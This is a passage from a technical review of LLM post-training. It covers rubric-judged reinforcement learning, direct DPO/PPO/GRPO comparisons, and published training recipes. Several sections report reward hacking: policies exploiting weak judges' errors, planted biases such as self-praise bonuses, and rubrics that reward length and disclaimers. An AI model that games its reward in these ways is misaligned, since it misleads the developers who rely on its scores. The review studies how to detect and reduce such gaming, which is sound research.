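Every 25 training steps, the team measured what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures cover only newly credited criteria, so they don't measure what share of all the policy's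 credits were wrong.

The panel's own scores show what the policy gained. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench, marked by GPT-4.1, gave a similar picture:

| Training judge | Untrained | Best score | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.214 | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.277 |
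| Strong | 0.214 | 0.319 at step 350 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain after the peak. (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, which doesn't match their table.) The policy still finished well above the untrained model, so at least some of the improvement that Gunjal and colleagues found with the same judge was probably real.

A larger policy didn't solve the problem. With the weak judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their share of wrongly credited new criteria started at the same level as the smaller model's and rose by about 25 percentage points.

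The team used language models to describe 53,447 wrongly given credits and sort them into types. In about 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge accepted something the answer only implied, or a claim without the explanation the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, the answer was close to the right topic but didn't make the required point. For example, one criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. A judge might wrongly give credit for mentioning only the rise in plasma volume, or for any discussion of blood in pregnancy.

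The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. That suggests a general difficulty with applying written criteria rather than a problem specific to GPT-4o-mini.

As with reward models, a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how it behaves in training. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, where 100 means perfect agreement with experts' pass or fail labels. The strong judge and the members of the panel scored about 80 in both. This gap of four to six points on a fixed set of answers became much larger when a policy was trained against each judge. However, GPT-4 models wrote the fixed answers, and a trained policy writes differently.

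Training with a badly biased judge can leave a model worse than it was before training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward. A rubric judge scored each answer, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench prompts with and without this bonus. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

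In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy didn't learn to exploit the bias. On a dataset of instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words around step 116 but a bonus for self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, so rewards for good answers also reinforced the words. Self-praise was more common in bad answers. A short trial run may therefore not reveal a bias that a policy would exploit in a longer one.

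### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared how the policy trained with the strong judge and the untrained model answered medical prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

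| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judge errors can't explain this result, since the panel members were applying the rubric themselves when they preferred the trained policy. The likelier cause is the balance of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer, but they can't anticipate every false or irrelevant statement a model might add.

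The policy followed these incentives. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of safety disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while the share of error criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across training, answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly varied with the criteria met. The answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

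The team didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so the experiment doesn't establish that the imbalance caused the decline. The judges working without the rubric weren't neutral, because their instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes favoured the untrained model. Their preference for that model was much weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among those with a clear majority verdict, they chose it 57% of the time, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench's own rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, and the trained policy's score on them rose. Training seems to have made the answers more complete but also longer, with more errors, so whether they became better overall depends on how a reader weighs completeness against length and errors.

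### Testing the remedies

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by judges without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even with the strong judge, the policy trained in science won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. A better judge reduces both problems but can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. It also costs more for every answer in training.

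Stopping training early helps here, as it does in RLHF, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop without an outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy learned what the rubrics tended to reward. It tracked the panel's score in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in that score.

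In the same test, the panel scored the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model could read the medical rubric. The policy trained with the weak judge scored 0.38 without seeing the rubric. The untrained model could therefore already meet most of the criteria when it knew what they were.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) vary the rubric during training. At each step they remove a random share of the criteria, keep at least three, and score all the answers to a prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the score on steps when that criterion is missing.

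On average, dropping a share *f* of the criteria only shrinks an answer's lead over its group by that share, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this. But the lead also varies with which criteria are dropped, and it varies more when it comes from fewer criteria. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 1 point on the full rubric, one through a single criterion and the other through five criteria worth 0.2 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being absent, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second's has 0.22. The policy gets a noisier signal for narrow gains than for broad ones. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, but haven't shown that it is the cause.

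They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, scored the models' answers to separate test prompts every 20 training steps. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
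| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline in later training but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout to step 600. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and the smallest model gained nothing from dropping half. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

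Removing criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing each group together improved results further at every model size. But the stronger judge in these tests still marked answers against rubrics, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults the rubrics omit.

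Repairing rubrics before training addresses such omissions more directly. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write a bad answer that still satisfies every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and further checks ensure that the bad answer now loses marks and the valid criteria are kept. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

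On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written directly by a model ranked the better answer higher 70.1% of the time. Repairing the rubrics raised this to 77.1% and hardly lengthened them, while the best competing method reached 74.0%. The figure was only 71.7% when a model described possible faults without writing a bad answer, so writing out the bad answers seems to matter.

The team then used the rubrics to train three small models with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, usually by a modest margin. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with the original rubrics, 32.4% with the best competing method and 33.6% with the repaired rubrics. The team didn't compare the training judge with a stronger one over time, so the evidence on reward hacking is indirect.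 The repair also depends on a language model to recognise a bad answer, so it can't fix faults that the model overlooks.

A developer can also leave as few decisions as possible to an LLM judge. Yu and colleagues decide for each criterion, instead of for the whole task, whether a program can check it. If a criterion has a definite value, a language model copies the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The LLM judge scores the remaining criteria. The copying model never receives the correct value, and neither model receives the image in the question, so they can't supply what the policy left out.

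Their scoring gives 0 to any answer that fails an essential criterion. The answer that recommends all 780 mEq of bicarbonate at once would then get 0 instead of 0.43. But Answer B, which recommends the safe dose, would also get 0 because it skipped the formula, which the rubric lists as essential. Such a rule helps only if the rubric reserves "essential" for criteria that every acceptable answer must meet.

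On all three training sets, a 30-billion-parameter model that handles images and text scored higher with the combined rewards than with ordinary checkable rewards, by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points over 15 benchmarks. Yu and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using those same benchmarks, which probably inflated both methods' scores. Their judge was trained on checkable labels and agreed with the labels for 95.0% of criteria on held-out data.

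GRPO ran in the same way with programs, judges and mixtures of the two, so the algorithm isn't limited to checkable tasks. But whether a task is checkable does affect how long a developer can safely train. A sound checker leaves the policy few mistakes to exploit, whereas a rubric needs a learned judge, which brings back the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF's reward models. For open-ended tasks, a developer therefore needs a second evaluation that the training reward doesn't use, preferably including people and some judgements made without the rubric.

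## Experiments that compare the methods directly

Developers usually report each method's results on their own models, data and benchmarks, so readers can't rank the methods by their published scores. In a direct comparison, researchers train the same starting model with each method. The first large comparisons, in 2024, were between DPO and PPO.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on dialogue and code generation. PPO did better in every case. The team's 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of the competition programming problems in CodeContest when it could submit 10 of 1,000 attempts at each problem. AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system, had solved 16.4%. The team traced much of DPO's weakness to a mismatch between the answers in the dataset and the model's own. DPO improved when they first fine-tuned the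 model on answers from the dataset, or collected judgements of its new answers.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data improved results by at most 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains.

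PPO's lead over standard DPO in these comparisons could come from training on new answers and not from its update rule.

### One scorer for DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with several versions of DPO, using the same scorers for all of them. A program marked the maths answers, and a ready-made reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests. GRPO used the scores directly. For DPO, the team paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one for maths problems, and the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for user requests.

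The DPO runs differed in how often the team updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers. In offline DPO, the original model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the team updated the copy after every training step, and in semi-online DPO they updated it less often. The table shows percentage accuracy on three maths tests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
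| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500. The standard errors on that test are 1.1 to 1.6 points, too large to rank the last four rows. These errors cover only the variation between sampled answers, and variation between training runs would add to them.

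In the maths runs, online and semi-online DPO also updated the reference model during training, while offline DPO kept it fixed, which may have held its policy closer to its starting point. On user requests, where all the DPO runs kept the reference model fixed and used the same settings, the gap was larger. Two versions of GPT-4 judged these answers on AlpacaEval (as a length-corrected win rate) and Arena-Hard.

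| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

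With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval, offline DPO gained 7 points and online DPO gained 31. The scores above put online DPO's average advantage over offline DPO at about 58% on AlpacaEval and 44% on Arena-Hard. The paper's text gives 56.6% and 45.6%, apparently because it mixes up two columns. These runs used only 1,000 prompts and repeated each up to 48 times, so new answers may have mattered more than they would with a larger set of prompts.

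Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four columns. Its 7.9-point lead on AlpacaEval with the older judge is several times the standard error. But on Arena-Hard, GRPO led by 3.9 points with GPT-4o as the judge, while online DPO led with the other judge. These results are too inconsistent to show that either method is better in general.

Changing the loss made little difference on maths. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every wrong one, so that DPO learned from the whole group as GRPO does. This didn't substantially change the results, and neither did adding GRPO's loss. An extra imitation term on the chosen answers didn't help either. The team thinks this is because the chosen answers hadn't become much less likely without it, so likelihood displacement seems to have been mild in these runs.

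The policy's next-token choices became much less varied in all the online and semi-online maths runs, with both DPO and GRPO. The loss of variety that researchers have measured after GRPO may therefore come from online training on right-or-wrong rewards in general. Offline DPO may also reduce variety, but the team measured variety only on newly generated answers, which for offline DPO came from the original model.

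### Training on both kinds of reward

The same team also used online DPO to train on maths and user requests together. The program scored the maths answers, and the reward model scored the responses to user requests. GPT-4o judged the answers on the two open-ended benchmarks.

| Training data | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
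| User requests only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| User requests, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then user requests | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on user requests alone cut Math500 accuracy by 12 points, and training on them after maths removed the maths gains. Training on a mix of the two kept nearly all of the gains in both areas. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the open-ended benchmarks include maths and coding questions, which would explain why some maths training also improves scores on those benchmarks.

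Differences in the amount of data may also explain part of this. The run on user requests alone used 1,000 of them, the mixed run used 50,000 plus maths problems, and the run that ended with user requests used 100,000. That last model scored 78.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it had become much worse at maths. Its high score probably reflects some adaptation to what automated judges rate highly.

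### Why fresh answers help

The usual explanation is coverage, meaning whether a dataset contains the kinds of answers the policy is likely to write. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every answer a policy might give. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies close to the reference model, because the KL penalty on newly sampled answers keeps the policy in that region.

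Suppose the original model makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 answers. A dataset of 1,000 pairs of its answers would contain about two examples of the mistake. If training accidentally raises the rate to 20%, offline DPO still trains on only those two examples. An online method that samples eight answers to each of 32 prompts would produce about 51 examples in a single batch, and the scorer could give them low scores.

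Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Understanding the Performance Gap Between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. They saved the data from an online run, shuffled it and used it for offline training. The offline policy had the same coverage but still did worse, so coverage may be necessary but doesn't explain the whole gap. They also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two answers was preferred, while online training made them better at writing answers.

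Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if a reward model learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO, its scores for new answers add no information beyond those pairs. They argue that online training still helps because judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn its task from fewer examples. In their experiments, the advantage disappeared for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge.

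This objection is weaker when the scorer adds information that isn't in the pairs. A program that checks attempts against the correct answers does this each time it marks a new one. The reward model in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments did too, because it had been trained on other data. Their online runs therefore had new information as well as new answers, and the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

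The semi-online results show that the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the policy. With 64 prompts per step, a generating copy that is updated every 100 steps answers 6,400 prompts between updates. On maths, this worked as well as updating after every step, presumably because the policy hadn't changed much in between. It did not work as well on user requests.

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, report a much larger gap. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to estimate causal effects, such as how a treatment changed the chance of recovery, from a set of probabilities. After a short imitation stage, the model answered 51.0% of questions correctly on CaLM, a test of such problems. Further training on 3,500 questions gave these results:

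| Further training | Accuracy on CaLM |
|---|---|
| DPO | 52.4% |
| KTO | 57.4% |
| Imitation | 70.2% |
| PPO | 92.1% |
| GRPO | 93.5% |

PPO and GRPO trained the model on its own attempts, with rewards for a correct final answer and the right format. DPO's pairs came from the full DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. R1 had a worked solution to follow when it wrote the chosen answers, but not when it wrote the rejected ones. When R1 got a question right every time without the solution, the team used as the rejected answer one that was long-winded, skipped steps or departed from the standard solution, so those pairs differed in style rather than correctness.

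The 41-point gap between DPO and GRPO therefore reflects differences in answers, feedback and loss. PPO and GRPO used the same questions and rewards, and both trained on new answers. They finished 1.4 points apart. Their gap was wider on some of the harder variants. When the model had to notice that a question left out necessary information, GRPO scored 86.5% and PPO 78.2%. The two runs also differed slightly in beta, which was 0.001 for PPO and zero for GRPO.

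### About 240 runs on one model family

Li compared more methods, using shared software and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on GSM8K problems. The DPO pairs came from the model's own answers, imitation used the dataset's solutions, and the online methods sampled four answers per problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on GSM8K before this training. The table shows scores after training, including those on MATH, whose harder problems weren't used in training.

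| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| Imitation | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |

The GRPO variant scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, while repeated runs of each method varied by about 0.6 points. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher, at 34.0% compared with 32.5%. Li suggests that online training starts to help once a model solves enough problems to learn from its successes.

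On MATH, the five methods finished within 0.54 points of each other, so an advantage on GSM8K didn't carry over to harder problems. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training, but this is a broader claim than the result supports. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on more varied maths problems, and the methods they compared did differ on Math500.

Two other members of the GRPO family, GSPO and CISPO, did much worse at this size, scoring 39.6% and 5.2%. CISPO clipped 73% to 85% of its updates, so its low score was probably due to its settings or implementation. The spread within the GRPO family was larger than the gap between its best member and DPO.

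Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance, so Li used a stricter threshold of 0.26%.

That makes false discoveries rare but real improvements hard to detect. ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning without a reference model, scored 4.1 points above DPO but missed the threshold. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five runs, a variant with the same spread would have needed to lead by about six points to be significant. The experiment therefore rules out large gains from these variants under their default settings, but not gains of a few points.

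The repeated runs also contain an unexplained inconsistency. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods each ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs, which suggests identical training, yet every method's accuracy varied between runs.

Li claims that the methods' rankings reverse as models grow. SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. In that scoring, an answer counted as correct only if it was in the required format. With more lenient marking, SimPO scored 81.0% at 7 billion parameters, behind IPO, KTO and DPO, which scored 85.0%. Much of the reversal therefore reflects how well the models followed the required format.

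The reversal also doesn't cover GRPO, because Li ran no online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters. The study has a single author, uses one model family and didn't test coding, instruction following or human preferences. Its GRPO result is good evidence about a small model on easy maths, but only weak evidence about larger models.

### The quality of stated reasoning

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether the two methods affect how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. Accuracy doesn't measure this faithfulness. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K problems and evaluated them on 200 others.

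A language-inference model estimated whether the written reasoning logically implied the reference explanation, and a larger language model rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.49 on the first measure and DPO 0.31. On the second, GRPO scored 0.75 and DPO 0.58. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 75.5% and 74.0%, a difference of three questions.

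Neither measure tests faithfulness directly. A model could reach its answer by a shortcut and then write a clear, correct solution that scores highly on both. A more direct test plants a misleading hint in the question and checks whether the model mentions using it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe such tests by other researchers but didn't run one, so they show that GRPO's written solutions were better but not whether they were more faithful.

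The training signals also differed. GRPO's rewards covered the format, the final answer and consistent use of numbers, while DPO used about 1,200 pairs from a public dataset. The paper gives no scores for the untrained models, so it is unclear whether GRPO improved the reasoning or DPO made it worse.

### Opinions in the training data

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training data contain more of one group's opinions than another's. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100%. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with imitation alone, or with imitation followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order.

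All five training sequences amplified imbalances in the training data on the questions it covered. For example, if 70% of the examples gave one group's answers and the trained model gave those answers 90% of the time, it would have amplified the imbalance by 20 points. The effect was weaker in the two sequences that ended with GRPO than in the other three, and weakest when DPO came just before GRPO. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the mix in the data.

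DPO's formula shows one way that amplification can arise. Suppose 70% of the pairs on a question favour answer A over answer B. The loss is lowest when beta times the gap between the two log-ratios is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference. With beta at 0.1, the gap has to be 8.5. If A and B started out equally likely, A would become about 4,800 times as likely as B, so the model would almost always choose the majority's answer.

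Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO may have left the models so confident that GRPO's samples varied little, which gave GRPO less to learn from. The earlier stages used balanced data, so a final stage that changed the models little would also amplify little. The weak amplification may therefore mean that GRPO learned less from the unbalanced data, not that it treated the groups more fairly.

A second experiment supports this reading and shows that a method that resists picking up an imbalance can also be worse at removing one. The team started with models that already leaned towards one party and tried to restore balance with further training. A second round of imitation restored it with a roughly even mix of opinions. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing opinions when the initial lean was extreme. For some models, training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any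 mix.

Liu and colleagues also had the models answer maths, knowledge and common-sense questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' political and religious leanings, though the data contained no opinion questions. The transfer was strongest from teachers trained with imitation and then GRPO, and weakest from those trained with imitation and then DPO, even though the teachers had similarly strong leanings.

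### When DPO did better

Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for DPO in a game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft (*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*). A 14-billion-parameter language model wrote step-by-step plans, and a separate agent tried to carry them out. The researchers used the agent's success rate as feedback to train the language model.

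| Planner | Success rate | Unsolved instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.11 | 234 |
| GRPO | 0.18 | 175 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 166 |

The gap between DPO and GRPO is too small to show that either method is better. The paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs for this comparison. The test set must have contained at least 234 instructions. Even at that size, two equally good planners would typically differ by about ten unsolved instructions if their results were independent, and the DPO and GRPO planners differed by nine. Both methods clearly improved on the untrained planner.

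The paper's explanation for DPO's lead is also doubtful. It argues that GRPO does worse because reward sizes vary between instructions, whereas DPO only has to rank plans for the same instruction. But standard GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which removes most of that variation.

Mohammadi and colleagues found a larger lead for DPO in a small model. At 3 billion parameters, DPO answered 16.5% of 200 questions correctly and GRPO 5.5%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But both scored worse than the corresponding models with half as many parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the shared training settings, so the result is weak evidence of which method is better when properly tuned.

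### What the designs mix together

The table compares several of these results by what the methods had in common. Positive differences favour GRPO.

| Comparison | Same feedback | Both trained on new answers | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO and GRPO, Math500 (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | −0.6 points |
| PPO and GRPO, CaLM (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | +1.4 |
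| Offline DPO and GRPO, Math500 (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Yes | No | +4.4 |
| DPO and GRPO variant, GSM8K at 1.5 billion (Li) | Unclear | No | +8.9 |
| DPO and GRPO, GSM8K at 7 billion (Mohammadi and colleagues) | No | No | +28.5 |
| DPO and GRPO, GSM8K at 14 billion (Mohammadi and colleagues) | No | No | +1.5 |
| DPO and GRPO, CaLM (Chen and colleagues) | No | No | +41.1 |

The tasks and models differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the methods' results were close when they used the same feedback and made the same use of new answers. The large gaps came from experiments that changed several things at once.

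The experiments also differ in tuning, and a method's rank can depend on how much effort went into finding settings that suit it. Mohammadi and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate at every size, which may suit one method better than the other. Li gave each DPO variant its published default settings. Lanchantin and colleagues chose different values of beta for DPO and GRPO, and separate settings for maths and user requests.

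Methods given the same number of training passes can still use different amounts of computing. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a run of the GRPO variant took 2.8 GPU-hours and a DPO run took 0.33. With 2.8 GPU-hours, a developer could have trained DPO on newly generated pairs or tried eight different settings, and either might have narrowed the 8.9-point gap.

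## How published training recipes combine the methods

Developers often use several methods on the same model, although comparative experiments test DPO, PPO and GRPO as alternatives. The RLHF Book divides training into three parts. Imitation teaches the format of an answer, preference training shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards improves skills such as maths and coding.

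### Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

The Tulu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in late 2024, follow this division closely. After imitation training, Ai2 used DPO on pairs of answers judged by GPT-4o, and then PPO on checkable rewards. Many of the DPO pairs included answers from Tulu itself.

DeepSeek trained its R1 model without DPO. It first had the model imitate a few thousand readable worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on tasks that a program could check. A second round of imitation used about 800,000 examples. Roughly three-quarters were reasoning solutions, mostly selected from the model's own output, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.

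The last stage used GRPO again, with programs scoring the reasoning tasks and reward models scoring general requests. DeepSeek added the reward models' preference scores only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

### GLM-5: one skill at a time

Zhipu's recipe in *GLM-5* (2026) has five stages. The model first learns by imitation, then goes through three stages of reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general requests. The last stage restores skills lost along the way. The imitation data include recorded coding sessions that contain mistakes. Zhipu left the mistakes in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

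The reasoning stage trains on a mix of maths, science, coding and tool-use problems. It uses a version of GRPO from which Zhipu removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement. The team chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. A judge model or test system for each subject marks each answer as a pass or fail.

The group size is 32, which suits problems this hard, because smaller groups would more often contain no correct answer.

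Zhipu also had to deal with the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. It excluded a token from the update if the two gave it probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two. Performance also dropped sharply within a few training steps when the routine that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to could return different results for the same input. A GRPO run may therefore fail because of a fault like this one rather than a weakness in the algorithm.

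For agent tasks, the model works in environments with checkable outcomes, including software projects, command-line tasks and searches that take several steps. General requests need a mixture of scorers, and Zhipu gives reasons for using all three of its types:

| Scorer | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a rule can express |
| Reward model | Consistent scores, efficient training | Easier for the policy to exploit |
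| Generative judge | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

A generative judge is a language model that writes out its assessment or score. Averaging four independent judgements of the same answer would halve the random variation but take four times the compute. Zhipu also included expert human answers as examples of style, because training only on machine-written answers tended to make the model's writing wordy and formulaic.

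The last stage is on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal. Here the teachers are the checkpoints from earlier stages. For each token *y_t* that the policy writes, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the policy gave the token a probability of 20%, the advantage is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 40% and −1.39 when the teacher gives it 5%. Zhipu uses these advantages in the same loss as for reasoning, with one answer per prompt. In ordinary GRPO, the policy would learn nothing from a group of one, because the answer's score would always equal the group's average. Here the policy is compared with the teacher instead, so it needs neither a group nor a judge.

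Zhipu added this stage because training on one goal after another can weaken earlier skills. NVIDIA also trains its Nemotron-Cascade models on one area at a time, starting with RLHF and then moving through instruction following, maths, code and software engineering. NVIDIA reports that later stages rarely damaged earlier skills, and that starting with RLHF also improved reasoning. Forgetting may therefore depend on the order of the stages and the data in each.

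### DeepSeek-V4: separate specialists

For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a specialist for each area, using imitation followed by GRPO, and then distilled the specialists into one model. This replaced its earlier approach of combining different kinds of task in a single reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek also ran separate training for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers and different limits on the amount of text the model could use.

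DeepSeek used rules and tests to score tasks that are easy to check. For the others, it replaced the usual reward model with a generative judge guided by rubrics. The policy acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge responses and to generate them. According to DeepSeek, this makes scoring robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can use its reasoning when it judges.

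DeepSeek describes these benefits without giving figures. The arrangement is also risky because a model that has learned a false claim may both write it and give it full marks. Training the judge on human annotations should correct some of these errors, but a developer copying the method would still need an independent judge for testing.

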